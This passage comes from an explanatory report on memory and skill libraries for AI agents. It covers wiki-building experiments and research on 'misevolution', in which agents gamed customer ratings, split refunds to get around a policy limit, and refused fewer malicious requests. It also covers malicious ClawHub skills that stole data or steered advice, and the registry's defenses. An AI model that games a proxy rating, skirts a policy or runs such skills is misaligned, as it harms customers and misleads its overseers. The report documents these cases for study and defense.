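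Anthropic also tested individual instructions for using the memory. When it told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the gain from memory. This is probably because an agent also learns things when it answers correctly, such as which table holds the sales figures, and the rule kept it from saving them. Skills written from failures alone also did harm in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

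Without being told to, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and then test its guesses explicitly, its score nearly doubled. Because the instruction asked for both, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

Anthropic concludes that its strongest models need instructions on what the memory is for, but not on exactly how to use it. It now tells them to save a note when someone asks or when something is clearly worth keeping, and leaves the rest to their judgment. This approach may not work for every agent, since GPT-6 Luna needed much more specific guidance in Continual-ARC.

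### When a wiki helps more than search

In its largest experiment, Anthropic had Claude build a wiki from about 350,000 internal files, or roughly 420 million tokens. The files came from Stainless, a software company Anthropic bought in May. Opus 5 agents worked through 128 sessions, each continuing from the last. They explored the files, wrote and linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the sources. Anthropic then asked Claude 25 questions and measured the share of grading criteria that its answers met.

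When Claude could consult only the wiki, it met 13% of the criteria after two building sessions and 48% after 128, still below the 53% it reached by searching the original files without a wiki. With both the wiki and the files, its score rose from 54% to 61%, and it used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The wiki therefore worked better as a guide to the files than as a replacement for them. The eight-point advantage over searching the files alone is modest, though, and comes from only 25 questions, so a different set could change it.

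The wiki's benefit depended on what the questions required. Anthropic also used documents about company mergers and tasks from the legal benchmark Harvey LAB. On 24 questions about mergers, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. More than half of these questions needed information from several files, and many called for judgment or arithmetic. On another task, where Claude could usually find each required fact by searching a single document, the wiki gave no clear advantage.

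A wiki can also fail to condense its sources. Claude built a 68-page, 203-kilobyte wiki from ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes, so reading the wiki would have taken longer than reading the documents.

*Raw RAG beat our memory system on fact recall* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) found a similar result for simple lookups in a small test. It compared ordinary search over 204 session summaries with a memory system that had turned the same summaries into a graph of facts. On 40 questions about specific details, the top five search results contained the answer 97.5% of the time, against 60% for the memory system. Eleven of the facts were missing from everything the memory system returned. The questions favoured search, because Alfred and Bob made them by blanking out a detail in the original text. Still, the missing facts show that a summary can leave out needed details when its writer doesn't know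 what someone will ask later.

### Several agents writing to one table

Dreaming can run faster if several agents build the memory together, but they can also undo one another's work. Anthropic found this in a simulated company acquisition, in which Claude had to write a legal brief from a set of contracts. The agents built the memory as a wiki and all entered contract terms into one shared table. They overwrote each other's entries, summarised some terms badly and left others out. The brief based on this wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts on the grading list, or 72%.

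Overwriting happens when two agents start from the same version. Suppose agents A and B both open a table with ten rows. A adds a row about a lease and saves the table. B, whose copy still has ten rows, adds a row about a loan and saves that copy over A's. The lease row is lost, although neither agent deleted it.

A memory store can prevent this by checking version numbers. Each agent includes the version it read when it saves, and if the table has changed since then, the store rejects the save and the agent must reread the table. Unsigned notes on an Anthropic talk, published by AI Learning, describe such a check. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that agents can share a store without overwriting one another, and that a log records which agent and session produced each memory. In this example, a version check preserves the lease row but doesn't verify that the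 row describes the lease correctly.

Anthropic solved the problem by having Claude examine the failures, propose new instructions for building the wiki, and rebuild it. In the new version, each contract had its own page, which a single agent wrote and which quoted the terms word for word. The brief based on the rebuilt wiki covered more than the 72% covered by the original brief.

This result doesn't show which change helped most, since Anthropic rebuilt the wiki with all of them. Quoting the terms could have fixed the poor summaries even if the agents had kept sharing a table. Claude also revised the instructions after seeing failures on the same task, so a new set of contracts would be a fairer test. Separate pages have an advantage regardless of this result, because a bad edit to one page leaves the others intact, as with ACE's separate entries.

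### What offline review needs and what it costs

Dreaming can correct a note only if the log still contains evidence against it. At Mt. Moon, a summary that read "Crossed Mt. Moon" would have been consistent with the wrong note, so comparing the two would have changed nothing. Lorica recommends that companies prioritize verified fixes and hard-won lessons over conversation histories. This makes sense for what an agent reads during a task, but the system still needs the original histories to check those fixes later.

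In the refund agent's case, a complete log can expose some mistakes but not others. Monday's log still contains the policy page, so a dream could add any condition that the lesson left out. Wednesday's log of the split refund contains two confirmation numbers but no policy page. A dream that reads only Wednesday's log will probably keep the shortcut, while one that also reads Monday's might detect the conflict. If the shop changes its limit after the last session, no log contains the new rule, so someone has to add new evidence, for instance by having the agent reopen the policy page.

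Reviewing logs also takes computing time, which is wasted unless later sessions use the result. In the Stainless experiment, the wiki saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each of the 128 building sessions had used a million tokens (an invented figure), the wiki would have saved as many tokens as it took to build after 6,400 questions. Better answers could make it worthwhile sooner. A wiki may be worth building for a company whose staff consult the same files every day, but perhaps not for a single legal brief.

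If the system has to keep the log anyway, the agent could search it directly, as Kumar (2026) argues in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the company Hatchery. Writing notes means discarding details before anyone knows which ones the next task will need, whereas an agent that searches the log can choose after it sees the question. Kumar reports that an agent searching its own log matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing for strong models. Anthropic's merger questions suggest that organised pages can still help when an answer depends on several documents.

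Direct search also depends on the agent knowing when to search, a weakness that benchmark questions may not reveal. At Mt. Moon, Claude believed it had already crossed the mountain, and when it fell off the ledge, it found another explanation. An agent in that position would have little reason to look up where the Pokémon Center was. A scheduled review can check the note even if the agent never doubts it.

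## When stored successes weaken safety, and bad skills spread between users

The session log could expose the note about Mt. Moon because the note was false, but a library can also do harm when every record in it is accurate. Suppose the refund agent stores each conversation with the customer's rating. Customers who got their money back usually gave five stars, while those who got only an explanation of the policy gave two. The agent may learn from these records to refund people who only asked a question.

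Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for cases in which an agent that improves itself through its work also changes in harmful ways nobody intended. Their experiments on memory and tools show how this can happen without an attacker.

### Fewer refusals after harmless work

SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and stored strategies from its attempts. This memory raised the share of problems it solved from 46% to 60%. Shao and colleagues then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious software. Without the stored strategies, it refused 99.4% of them and fulfilled 0.6%. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and fulfilled 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its responses counted as neither.

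The strategies came from ordinary software repairs. But the prompt with memory was also longer, and it included an instruction to learn from past successes and use them on the current task. Either difference could have affected the refusals.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether length was responsible. Agents using ReasoningBank learned only from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests from the benchmark BrowserART. For comparison, the researchers replaced the lessons with additional system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out.

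| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer instructions alone made little difference, so the content of the lessons must explain most of the increase. Agent Workflow Memory also raised the rate for all seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested, on both web and household tasks. With GPT-4o, retrieving more lessons at a time made unsafe behaviour more common.

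Zhao and colleagues then read cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The lessons mostly explained how to complete a task and seldom when to stop. In 18% to 39% of the cases from the household tests, however, the main cause was that the lessons had corrected the format of the agent's output, which allowed it to finish tasks that formatting errors had previously blocked. Part of the increase in unsafe responses therefore came from the agent becoming more competent, not more willing to do harm.

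### When a rating replaces the goal

Shao and colleagues also tested whether memory could lead an agent to pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the model read six records of earlier interactions and how often each type of action had succeeded, then handled a new request. In one service case, the customer asks about the exchange policy, but refunds have the better record. In a medical case, the user has been shot, but reassurance had earned better ratings than sending people to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured the user and suggested deep breathing.

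None of the seven models responded unsafely without memory. With memory, human judges counted these unsafe responses in one run:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
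| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that the higher stakes in medicine and finance trigger the models' safety training. Claude Sonnet 4's reply to the gunshot victim fits this explanation. The model advised the user to call emergency services, and its reasoning was that the low ratings for such advice probably came from people who had no emergency. But GPT-5 made no unsafe choices in sales and five in medicine, so stakes can't explain the whole pattern.

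The test gives models an unusually strong reason to pursue the proxy. Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, and the service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so a model that gave an unnecessary refund was pursuing the goal in its instructions. The results therefore show that models follow a bad measure when they have one, but not how often a deployed agent would collect such records.

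In a simulation of 100 customer conversations using Qwen2.5-72B, the agent's safety on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. One rewarded shortcut may be enough to change an agent's behaviour, but the evidence is weak. The prompt printed for the simulated evaluator belongs to a different scenario, in which a customer rewards a salesperson for lying about a drone, so readers can't tell how the simulation rated refunds.

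Biased feedback can also reinforce bad procedures that are already in memory. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of sound and faulty workflows, such as one that shared documents without verifying them first. After each of three rounds, the system stored the agent's response. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of unsafe responses rose from 75.9% to 84.3% over the three rounds, and from 73.5% to 94.0% when a simulated user also praised shortcuts and complained about careful work.

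### Stored tools with hidden weaknesses

A tool that worked once can cause harm in a later task. Shao and colleagues gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents running on eight models. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an archive into a chosen folder and can save its code as a tool. It then unpacks another archive, whose files might end up outside that folder.

Agents acted unsafely on 65.5% of the second tasks, with averages ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In slightly more than half of these failures, the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it. The main results don't include agents that wrote new code for the second task, so they don't separate the effect of reuse from that of insecure coding in general.

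A tool that works well in one setting can also be inadequate in another. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

The agents were even worse at rejecting unsafe code from other people. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of the samples.

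### What the tested remedies achieved

Telling Qwen3-235B to first assess a project's safety raised its refusal rate to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. Because every sample was malicious, the test doesn't measure how often the agents would refuse harmless projects. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose a safety scan before storage and another check at each reuse, but they didn't test this.

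The remedy tested for memory was to remind the agent that stored experiences were only for reference and that it had to make its own decision. With the reminder, SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the tests with misleading ratings, unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The reminder didn't reduce SE-Agent's success on coding problems.

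Agents can also store examples of refusal. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, agents that met harmful requests during their work and stored their refusals became less likely to carry out such requests later, but they also began refusing harmless ones. Like any other lesson, a stored refusal needs to include the conditions under which it applies.

Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting their memories, which helped much more with advice than with procedures. After three rounds of biased feedback, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 83.1% of questions on subjects such as health and finance. Safety instructions lowered this to 53.7%, and adding the correction tool brought it to 26.9%. On workflow tasks, the corresponding rates were 90.4%, 85.5% and 81.7%. An agent may recognise a false medical claim from its general knowledge, but an unsafe step is harder to notice in a procedure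 that otherwise works.

Ordinary maintenance can undo such repairs. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a system that keeps memories only for their effect on task performance will gradually lose the ones that protect safety. For example, a rule against splitting refunds would reduce the number of confirmations the agent gets, so a system that scored entries by confirmations would mark the rule as harmful and delete it. The shop can prevent this by keeping the rule in instructions that the system isn't allowed to prune.

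### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The harms described so far come from agents' own experience. A shared library also exposes each user to other people's skills, including some designed to do damage.

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands and open files. In early 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Publishers didn't have to prove their identity.

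The security company Koi (2026) examined every skill on the registry around the start of February. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal published its own analysis, *From Automation to Infection* (2026), on 2 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* also gives a count by another security company, Antiy.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Start of February | 341 | 2,857 |
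| VirusTotal | 2 February | Hundreds, including 314 from one publisher | More than 3,016 |
| Antiy | 5 February | At least 1,184 | – |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 |

Antiy's count is higher than the one Koi gave eleven days later, so the companies probably counted differently. Both found that most of the skills came from very few sources. Koi attributed 335 of its first 341 to a single campaign, and Antiy traced all of its cases to twelve accounts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 used the same deception. Each appeared to do something useful but first required installing other software, which was the real threat.

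The malware could steal passwords, access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and private files. Jiang and colleagues describe theft at scale in their survey of agent skills, but the total damage is unknown. Koi and VirusTotal established that the skills were dangerous and publicly available, but neither reports how many people lost data or money.

### What the registry changed

In February 2026, OpenClaw began sending every published skill to VirusTotal for scanning (Underhill, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, 9 February 2026). The registry approved skills classified as harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw called the scan "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions written in ordinary language may not match any known malware.

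Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May and found five malicious skills that it hadn't blocked. Two delivered malware that steals data, and a third contained malware in a form that avoided detection. The other two used the agent itself for profit. One steered financial advice towards products that earned the skill's author a commission, and the other drew agents into a scheme to manipulate the price of a cryptocurrency token. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

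In June, OpenClaw announced a stricter check of each skill before publication. Three scanners examine the skill, and an AI agent gives a verdict based on their findings and the skill's origin and history. Each skill also comes with a card showing who published it, what it can do and what the check found. The registry verifies this information itself instead of relying on the publisher's description.

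OpenClaw released the results for 67,453 skills. The process rated 206 as malicious and 25,504, or 38%, as suspicious. A warning on so many skills gives users little help in choosing among them. The scanners seldom agreed, partly because they look for different things. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky capabilities and hidden instructions, flagged almost half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 rated malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. These figures don't measure the scanners' accuracy, because the agent that decided which skills were malicious had already seen the scanners' findings.

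### Matching the check to the cause

VirusTotal distinguishes carelessly written skills, such as those with passwords in their code, from malicious ones. The experiments with ratings show a third cause of harm, in which a skill scores well on what its owner measures without doing what the owner wants.

| Cause | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A refund skill leaves out a condition in the policy | Tests on cases with known answers |
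| Bad measure of success | High ratings encourage unnecessary refunds | A separate audit of whether each refund was due |
| Deliberate poisoning | A published skill installs malware | Checking the publisher and files, and running the skill in isolation |

More tests help find mistakes, but they can also make a bad measure look better supported. If skills are judged by customer ratings, for example, every unnecessary refund adds another high rating. Tests are also unreliable against an attacker, who can write code that stays inactive until the skill has passed.

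The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also argues that showing a skill works does not show it is safe, because turning a successful attempt into a skill can give the record more authority and a wider scope. For example, "Two refunds of $80 went through" describes one event, but once it becomes a skill, it is an instruction for every agent that loads it.

**Provenance** is the record of where a skill came from, including its publisher, its versions and the episodes behind it. A registry can use it to find every skill from a bad account at once. Users can also use it to find skills their agent wrote from episodes that involved a malicious skill, since deleting the original would leave those in place. But a skill with a known origin can still be wrong, as the refund shortcut was, even though it came from the shop's own agent and from real confirmation numbers.

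**Limited permissions** reduce the damage whatever the cause. VirusTotal recommends running skills in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and keeping agents away from passwords and personal data. This wouldn't stop the refund shortcut, because the agent needs permission to pay refunds. The shop could have its accounting system add up the refunds on each order and require a manager's code once they exceed $100. The system would then reject split refunds even if the skill stayed in the library.

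*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.9% of ClawHub skills had no stars or comments, although 85.1% of those that could be read showed signs of using privileges, such as access to credentials or the ability to run commands. Reviewing the most popular tenth of skills by hand would cover 46.9% of downloads. The rest would still need automatic checks and limited permissions, especially since attackers can publish hundreds of unreviewed skills.

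**Rollback** restores an earlier version after the other checks have failed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends keeping a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, and saved versions that the owner knows to be safe. The survey of always-on agents by Ding and colleagues found more research on accumulating stored information than on governing or removing it, and rollback was the rarest capability. They describe the 435 works they surveyed as a map of the field rather than a complete count, but an owner still can't assume that a memory system includes rollback.

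Restoring the library also does not undo changes made outside it. Some of the early ClawHub malware set up a scheduled task that kept running after the user removed the skill, and a stolen password remains usable until its owner changes it. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that an agent's actions in the outside world should remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them. If the shop recorded which skill the agent used for each refund, it could delete the skill and still find and review every payment made with the shortcut.
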